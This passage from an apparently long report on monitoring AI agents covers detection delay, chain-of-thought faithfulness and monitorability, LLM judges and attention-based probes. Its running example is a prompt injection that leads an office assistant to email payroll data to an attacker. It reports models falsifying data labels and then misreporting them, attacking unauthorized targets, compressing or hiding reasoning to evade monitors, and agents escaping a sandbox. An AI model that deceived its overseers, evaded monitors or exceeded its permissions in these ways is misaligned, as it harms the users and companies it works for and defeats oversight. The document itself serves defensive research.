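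The other result comes from TraceAegis, where the researchers tried learning rules from whole sessions instead of splitting them into short units. The F1 score, which combines recall with the share of alarms that are real, fell from 0.948 to 0.499 with one model and from 0.965 to 0.756 with another, because the rules mixed up visits to several hospital departments. This supports describing behaviour in small pieces, but it doesn't test separate domains, since the agent and its tools stayed the same. None of these studies tested that directly by training the same monitor before and after dividing an agent's tools, with the same tasks and attacks.

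Narrower domains could also make monitoring harder, because each domain produces fewer sessions to learn from. A domain that text from strangers can't reach should also have fewer attacks, so a smaller share of its alarms would be real. If attacks there fell to one in 100,000 sessions, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.0009% for half the alarms to be real.

### Detection delay

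An accurate alarm may still come too late. If call *t* does damage *dₜ* and the monitor stops the agent just before call *s*, the damage is

*d*₁ + *d*₂ + … + *d*ₛ₋₁

In the payroll theft, nearly all the damage comes from the email to the attacker, so the monitor keeps the salaries inside the company only if it stops the agent before that call. If the attacker had instead made the agent send 100 salaries in 100 separate emails, stopping it after the twentieth would have protected the other 80.

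Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues (2026), in *StepShield*, measured delay on sessions of coding agents, which language models had generated from 127 patterns of real incidents. For each harmful session, annotators marked the first harmful step, *s*ᵣ. If the detector's first alarm comes at step *s*_d, the early intervention rate is the share of detected sessions in which

*s*ᵣ ≤ *s*_d ≤ *s*ᵣ + 3

An alarm before *s*ᵣ doesn't count, because nothing has gone wrong yet. A set of 847 pattern-matching rules flagged 86% of the harmful sessions, but its early intervention rate was 0.23, slightly below the 0.24 that alarms at random times would have scored. More than three quarters of its alarms came during harmless steps. It gave a timely alarm in only about 20% of all harmful sessions (0.86 × 0.23). A detector that interpreted the meaning of the steps had an early intervention rate of 0.89.

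A rule set that reacts to harmless steps can stop an agent before it does harm, but it will also stop harmless sessions. Felicia and colleagues conclude that pattern-matching monitors in general are unsuited to real-time use, which is a broad claim to base on generated sessions. Their three-step window is also too generous for some attacks. In the payroll theft, the first harmful step is reading the payroll file, but an alarm during the final email to the manager would still count as early.

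Some attacks leave more time for detection. *Early Detection of Distributed Backdoors in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) studies an attack that plants pieces of malicious code through several agents and assembles them only after the last step. At its most permissive setting, a classifier flagged 99.1% of the unsafe runs, typically six steps after the first piece appeared and 12 steps before the end. It flagged almost none before the first piece appeared, when there was no malicious code to detect.

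How soon a monitor can act also depends on its design. Shavit's code checks a call in about six microseconds, so it can run before every call. The reasoning model takes about 3.6 seconds for each flagged call. TrajAD checks at fixed intervals and returns the agent to the point before the faulty step, which can restore a file but can't recall an email. Zavrak's detector needs the complete session, so in the payroll theft it would raise the alarm after the salaries had been transferred. The company could still cancel credentials and warn the staff whose bank details had leaked.

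Zavrak suggests extending the detector to unfinished sessions, where it would have less evidence. Even if the detector stayed as accurate, a company in the example above that paused the agent at every alarm would interrupt 7,093 harmless sessions to stop 93 attacks.

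## Monitoring that relies on what the model writes

Unlike Zavrak's detector, many monitors also read the model's written reasoning, or chain of thought, which the user may never see. In the payroll theft, the office assistant might have written "the email asks me to send the payroll file to the auditor", and a monitor could have stopped the next call. But the assistant might instead have written "the user needs this for the audit", or nothing.

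### Who produced the evidence

How far a monitor can trust a piece of evidence depends partly on who wrote it.

| Evidence | Who writes it | What it establishes | What it might contain in the payroll theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated reasons | The model | What the model wrote before it acted | "The user needs this for the audit" |
| Reports on its own work | The model | What the model told the user | "I sent the summary to your manager" |
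| Arguments of a call | The model | What the software will pass to the tool | The attacker's address and the salaries |
| Server's response | The tool server | What the model read next | "Message sent" |
| Operating-system, network and credential logs | Software outside the agent | Which files, addresses and keys a program used | One use of the payroll key |

The model writes the arguments of a tool call, but the tool also runs with those arguments. If the model's reasoning names the manager as the recipient but the argument contains the attacker's address, the email goes to the attacker. A monitor that checks the address therefore checks what the agent is actually requesting, which may not match the reasoning written before the call. Arguments don't show what the tool does with the request, so they wouldn't have revealed postmark-mcp's hidden copies.

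Zavrak notes that a compromised server can also falsify its responses, for example by reversing the result of a safety check. Logs kept outside the agent are harder to falsify, as long as the agent can't edit them, but they don't record why the agent acted. Using the payroll key creates the same log entry whether the officer or an attacker asked for the audit.

A company that rents a model may receive only a summary of its reasoning, or no summary at all. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. In long simulated cybersecurity sessions, up to 80% of the reasoning summaries were missing (OpenAI, *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, 2026).

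### The argument, premise by premise

The case against relying on the model's own account has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A monitor's verdict is no better than the evidence behind it.
2. The model under suspicion writes some of that evidence.
3. A hijacked or mistaken model may write an account that doesn't match its actions.
4. Therefore, the model's account can't be the only ground for letting a call through.

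Taken literally, the premise about verdicts is too strong, because a monitor can combine several unreliable items into a fairly reliable verdict. It does hold for a monitor that has nothing except the model's account. If *R* is the text of that account, Bayes' rule gives

P(harmful | *R*) / P(harmless | *R*) = [P(*R* | harmful) / P(*R* | harmless)] × [P(harmful) / P(harmless)]

If a hijacked model writes "the user needs this for the audit" as often as an honest one does, the first fraction on the right is 1, and reading the account doesn't change the odds. A more capable monitor can't fix this, because the text contains no evidence of whether the model was hijacked.

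Checking a tool call's arguments is still useful even though the assistant writes them, just as it writes its stated reasons and reports. The assistant can give a false reason and still send the salaries, but it can't use send_email to reach the attacker without putting the attacker's address in the call.

A model's account of its actions can fail to match what it did even when the model doesn't intend to deceive. An assistant that misreads a request may send the wrong file and sincerely report sending the right one. An accurate report can also mislead by omission, as in the payroll theft, where the assistant correctly said it had sent the summary.

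Tests of Astra in the same system card provide direct evidence for this premise. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, gave Astra a simulated research task, and the model falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs. Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 36 of 100. Apollo puts little weight on Astra's low rate because the model often wrote that it suspected it was being tested. When the testers asked follow-up questions, Astra sometimes repeated the false claims or withheld a correction, so asking it about its work didn't reliably expose the false labels.

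AISI examined simulated cybersecurity sessions selected because they were likely to produce violations. In these sessions, Astra's reasoning always covered which targets it had permission to attack, but the model often went on to attack unauthorized targets. A monitor that treated this reasoning as a sign of care would have approved some of the worst sessions.

### Measuring whether reasoning reflects what drove an answer

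Researchers call a chain of thought faithful if it reflects what drove the answer. Monitorability is a looser standard. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines it as how well we can tell, from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence, what the system is doing and whether it is working as intended. A chain of thought can leave out much of what influenced the model and still contain enough for a monitor to catch a harmful plan.

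The best-known early test of faithfulness is from April 2025. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), a Brazilian magazine article, describes how Anthropic's researchers gave two models exam questions with hints about the answer. When a hint changed its answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time. The researchers also rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that matched the hints, and the models often invented justifications for those answers.

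A monitor that flagged a case only when Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint would have missed three quarters of these cases. That doesn't mean 75% of the reasoning was false. Exame also reports a July 2026 paper by Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava, which showed that a hint can shape the written steps without being named in them. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the hint test passed other measures of faithfulness. Hints in exam questions are also very different from instructions hidden in an email.

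*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, July 2025) called reading a model's reasoning a promising but imperfect safeguard, and warned that it might be fragile. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that leading models were poor at changing their reasoning on request. This was fairly reassuring on one point, since the reasoning is harder to fake if a model can't shape it at will.

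That result was out of date within six months. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with Astra in September, reports that Astra is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol. It has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information there. In the system card, OpenAI measured this control by giving models a problem and an instruction about how to write their reasoning, such as using only lowercase letters. When the chain of thought was 750 to 1,250 tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word), Astra followed the instruction 60.9% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and GPT-5.5 1.7%. In AISI's own version of the test, the rates were 93% for Astra and 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In both tests, models had less control over longer reasoning.

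To measure monitorability, OpenAI had a second model, the monitor, answer questions about what Astra had done, such as whether a planted hint had influenced Astra's answer or whether Astra had cheated on a coding task. The monitor saw Astra's reasoning, its actions, or both. The score is the monitor's recall (the share of bad cases it catches) multiplied by the share of harmless cases it correctly clears. A monitor that catches 80% of the bad cases and clears 90% of the harmless ones scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72.

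| What the monitor saw | Astra compared with GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|
| Reasoning only | Lower at most lengths of reasoning, with a smaller gap when the reasoning was long |
| Actions only | Higher |
| Both | Lower at most lengths |

Most of the decline came from Astra writing shorter reasoning, which left out evidence the monitor needed and was more often empty or nearly empty. In two of the tests, though, its reasoning was still less informative when OpenAI compared long chains of thought of equal length. The planted change affected Astra's answers, but the reasoning gave what looked like an independent justification. Anthropic found the same problem in 2025 in a much weaker model.

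The improvement in the actions-only score is only partly good news. In some tests, Astra's final answers were more open about what had influenced them, but in one test it scored better only because it was worse at hiding a violation.

OpenAI says much of its concern comes from tests in which it told Astra to avoid detection and the model sometimes succeeded. It also reports that Astra breaks safety and security restrictions less often than GPT-5.6 Sol. If both findings hold, a company using Astra would face fewer violations than with GPT-5.6 Sol, but each would be harder to find in the model's reasoning.

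### Will reasoning become harder to read?

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) examined possible causes. It measured how well models perform without written reasoning and how well they control their written reasoning, and treated both as imperfect signs of lower monitorability. Models that predict text better after their initial training also reason better without writing, and some architecture changes improve unwritten reasoning too. Reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers, and training on text written by other models can both increase a model's control over its written reasoning. The researchers conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more capable.

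A model's ability to control its reasoning doesn't prove that it is deceptive. The Russian business magazine Инк notes that in some of the study's trials, models with more control were no better at evading a monitor.

Astra uses a looped transformer, which runs its data through the same layers several times before writing the next token. Fortune (2026) reports that several safety experts worried more about the precedent than about Astra's own reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, warned that other companies might take the technique further even if OpenAI doesn't. OpenAI is fairly confident that the architecture doesn't explain Astra's greater control over its reasoning, which increased especially during reinforcement learning.

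Developers may be able to reverse some of this. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an extra stage of training that rewards reasoning for being informative about the model's output. In terms of information theory, it increases the mutual information between the reasoning *C* and the output *Y*:

*I*(*C*; *Y*) = *H*(*Y*) − *H*(*Y* | *C*)

Here *H* measures uncertainty, so the reward is higher when reading the reasoning leaves less doubt about what the model will do. The method uses no monitor, which matters because a model trained to satisfy a monitor might learn to hide things from it. The team deliberately made the reasoning of three test models less informative, and monitorability improved in all three with this method. But reasoning can predict that the model will email the auditor without revealing that a stranger asked for the email, so a high score wouldn't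 guarantee a faithful account.

### What reading the reasoning adds

The reasoning is still useful to a monitor. In OpenAI's tests, monitors that saw the reasoning, alone or with the actions, did substantially better than monitors that saw only actions. Exame also mentions conference papers that report problems found in the reasoning but missed by a monitor of actions.

Reading the model's reasoning helps most when a harmful action looks like an honest mistake. Suppose the personnel officer asks the assistant to shortlist job applicants, and it leaves out a strong one. The call that saves the list is the same whether the model overlooked her application, misjudged it, or followed an instruction hidden in a rival's. The reasoning might show which of these happened. Testers can also use the reasoning to judge when to distrust their results, because a model may write that it suspects it is being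 tested. OpenAI's tests suggest that when the harm is severe and obvious, such as deleting a database, the actions alone are usually enough to reveal it.

There is also a theoretical reason to expect written reasoning to be useful to a monitor on long tasks. An ordinary transformer has a fixed number of layers, *L*, so it can perform only about *L* sequential steps for each token it writes. A calculation that needs *D* sequential steps therefore needs at least *D*/*L* tokens. With 10,000 steps and 100 layers, the model has to write at least 100 tokens, which a monitor can read. If a looped transformer runs its layers four times per token, the minimum falls to 25.

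This bound doesn't guarantee that the text is readable. AISI could generally understand Astra's reasoning, but found it more compressed than that of earlier models, with more unclear phrases.

Models can also do longer tasks than before without writing down their steps. AISI estimated this using competition mathematics problems that the models had to answer without writing any reasoning. GPT-5.6 Sol solved half of the problems that take a person 3.6 minutes, while Astra solved half of those that take 30.9 minutes. AISI warns that Astra's figure may be too high if it saw some of the problems during training.

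The payroll theft took two calls and almost no planning. A model carrying out a complicated scheme of its own might reveal it through long reasoning, but following a short instruction in an email takes little reasoning.

Longer reasoning also costs more to run. Инк describes earlier OpenAI research in which a fairly small model with a long chain of thought sometimes matched a stronger model with a short one. The small model was easier to monitor but needed more computation, which a company handling millions of requests may not want to pay for.

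The argument's conclusion still holds despite these findings because it is narrow. A monitor may read the model's account and act on anything suspicious in it, but it can't treat a satisfactory account as sufficient reason to allow a call.

### A second model as judge

The monitor that reads this text is often another language model. Unlike a rule engine, it can judge cases that nobody wrote a rule for. But it still has only the same text as evidence, and it may share the agent's weaknesses.

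AISI tested this in a security simulation, using GPT-6.2 Astra to judge records in which GPT-6 Astra had committed a violation. According to Exame, the judge missed 19% of the violations when it saw only the actions and 51% when it also saw the full reasoning. OpenAI's system card gives neither the number of records nor an explanation, so we shouldn't assume the same effect elsewhere. The judge may have excused actions it would otherwise have flagged because the reasoning offered a plausible justification. AISI points to the risk that models from the same family miss similar problems. OpenAI had temporarily asked AISI to use only OpenAI models on the full reasoning, which AISI says made its evaluations less effective.

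A company can protect itself against this effect by running two judges separately, one on the actions and one on the reasoning, and acting if either raises an alarm. If they miss a share *m*ₐ and *m*ᵣ of the attacks, the pair misses at most the smaller of the two:

*m* ≤ min(*m*ₐ, *m*ᵣ)

In AISI's simulation, keeping the alarms from the actions-only judge would have kept the miss rate at or below 19%, however persuasive the reasoning was. Doing so also produces more false alarms, up to the sum of the two judges' false alarm rates.

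A judge may also read the same hostile text as the agent. The email with the hidden paragraph could contain a second paragraph addressed to any model reviewing the session. Shavit's reviewer avoids this by not seeing tool results, but it then lacks information that might explain a tool call. Running the judge in a separate process from the agent doesn't prevent this attack if the software copies the email into both contexts.

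*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, October 2026) compares 17 monitors on about 6,200 transcripts. Some transcripts contain prompt injections. In others, the user splits a harmful request into parts that each look innocent. The main comparison is between judging what the messages say and judging what the agent does.

An alarm counted as timely if it came between the agent's first harmful commitment, at message *E*, and the call that achieved the attacker's goal, at message *O*. If the first alarm comes at message *t*, this requires

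*E* ≤ *t* ≤ *O*

The four judges in the table all use Google's Gemma 4 model. Recall and timely alarms are shares of the attacks, with false alarms limited to 10% of harmless sessions.

| What the judge read and rated | Split requests: AUROC | Recall | Timely | Injections: AUROC | Recall | Timely |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest agent message; rated the action | 0.904 | 78.4% | 33.4% | 0.921 | 81.5% | 62.4% |
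| Whole session; rated the intent of the tasks | 0.960 | 95.6% | 16.6% | 0.521 | – | – |
| Whole session; rated the latest action | 0.952 | 94.3% | 43.3% | 0.985 | 99.7% | 94.9% |
| Quotations picked out by a first pass | 0.953 | 93.2% | 49.5% | 0.990 | 99.5% | 90.0% |

The judge that rated the intent of the tasks was little better than guessing at detecting injections. It has no recall figure because its false alarm rate never fell below 63%. The harmless sessions in that test also contain injected instructions, which the agent ignores, so a judge that reacts to hostile words flags these sessions as well as the harmful ones. Asking the judge to rate the agent's latest action instead, from the same text, almost solved the problem.

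The judges' timing was worse for the split requests. They caught most of these attacks, but usually flagged them before the agent had committed to anything harmful, often because of preparatory steps.

The judges also handled refusals badly. When the agent declined a harmful request at the first opportunity, judges instructed to rate the agent's actions still flagged 28% to 48% of the sessions on most models. They seem to have reacted to how harmful the conversation sounded.

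These results support judging actions, but they don't show that a judge can work without reading the agent's reasoning. The agent's messages usually contain some reasoning as well as calls, and Pramod and colleagues didn't measure how much that reasoning helped. One Gemma model wrote all the agents' messages and simulated the tools, though the team repeated the main comparisons with judges from other model families. Language models marked where the harm began in the split requests, and two of them chose the same message in only 67.5% of a sample of 40. The injections targeted the agent, so the benchmark also provides little evidence about attackers who try to fool the judge.

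With false alarms at 10% and one attack in 1,000 sessions, only about 1% of the best judge's alarms would be real.

### Reading the model's internals

A monitor can measure the computation that produced a tool call instead of relying on what the model writes. *MindGuard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses attention weights, numbers inside a language model that determine how much each earlier token contributes at each step. It is designed to detect when a poisoned tool description influences a call to another tool.

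When the model proposes a call, MindGuard does the following:

1. It divides the context into parts, such as the user's request and each tool's description, and divides the call into the tool's name and its arguments.
2. It discards tokens that attract a lot of attention from everywhere and carry little meaning.
3. It adds up the squares of the attention weights between each part of the context and each part of the call. Squaring reduces the effect of many tiny weights. The total, *w*, is that part's estimated influence on the call.
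4. For every tool the model did not call, it computes the ratio

α = *w*(uncalled tool) / (*w*(user's request) + *w*(called tool))

If α exceeds a threshold, MindGuard flags the call and names the uncalled tool as the source. Suppose an agent calls a file tool to open a private key, and the influences on that call are 0.2 from the user's request, 0.3 from the file tool's description, and 0.6 from an unrelated tool's description. Then α = 0.6 / (0.2 + 0.3) = 1.2, so the unrelated description had more influence than the other two combined. In a normal call, α should be close to zero.

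Wang and colleagues tested this on five small open models, two of them with and without reasoning, using attacks from MCPTox. Average precision is the share of alarms that are real, averaged over levels of recall. It was 94% to 99% when the harmless calls came from contexts with no poisoned description, and 81.6% to 98.1% when they came from contexts with a poisoned description that the model had ignored. MindGuard identified the right tool in at least 95% of the attacks it caught, and it took less than a second per call.

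Attention weights are harder to fake than an explanation, because the model doesn't compose them as text. They are still indirect evidence, since researchers disagree about whether attention shows what caused an output. Wang and colleagues claim only that it is a useful signal. A legitimate tool description with an instruction to call another tool first might also produce a high ratio.

MindGuard's ratio compares tool descriptions, so it wouldn't flag the payroll theft, where the instruction came from an email. *ChainWatch* (2026), which proposes a detector for multi-step attacks, notes that MindGuard's published tests include none. MindGuard also needs access to the model's internals, which only the model's provider or a company running an open model has. A company that rents a model can run Zavrak's detector on its own traffic, but it would have to ask the provider to run MindGuard.

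Some providers already monitor models' internal activity. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes a system in which activation probes look for patterns in that activity, reviewer models examine the model's reasoning and tool use, and investigating agents read the full transcript and decide whether to alert a person. When OpenAI replayed the records of the Hugging Face attack, the system raised an alarm about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox, more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI knew about that attack when it expanded the system, so the replay is a weak test of how it would handle a new one. Better evidence comes from a September incident in which a model in training reached the live internet. The system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert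 three minutes later. Neither result shows how much the probes contributed, because the other layers were checking the model's reasoning and actions at the same time.
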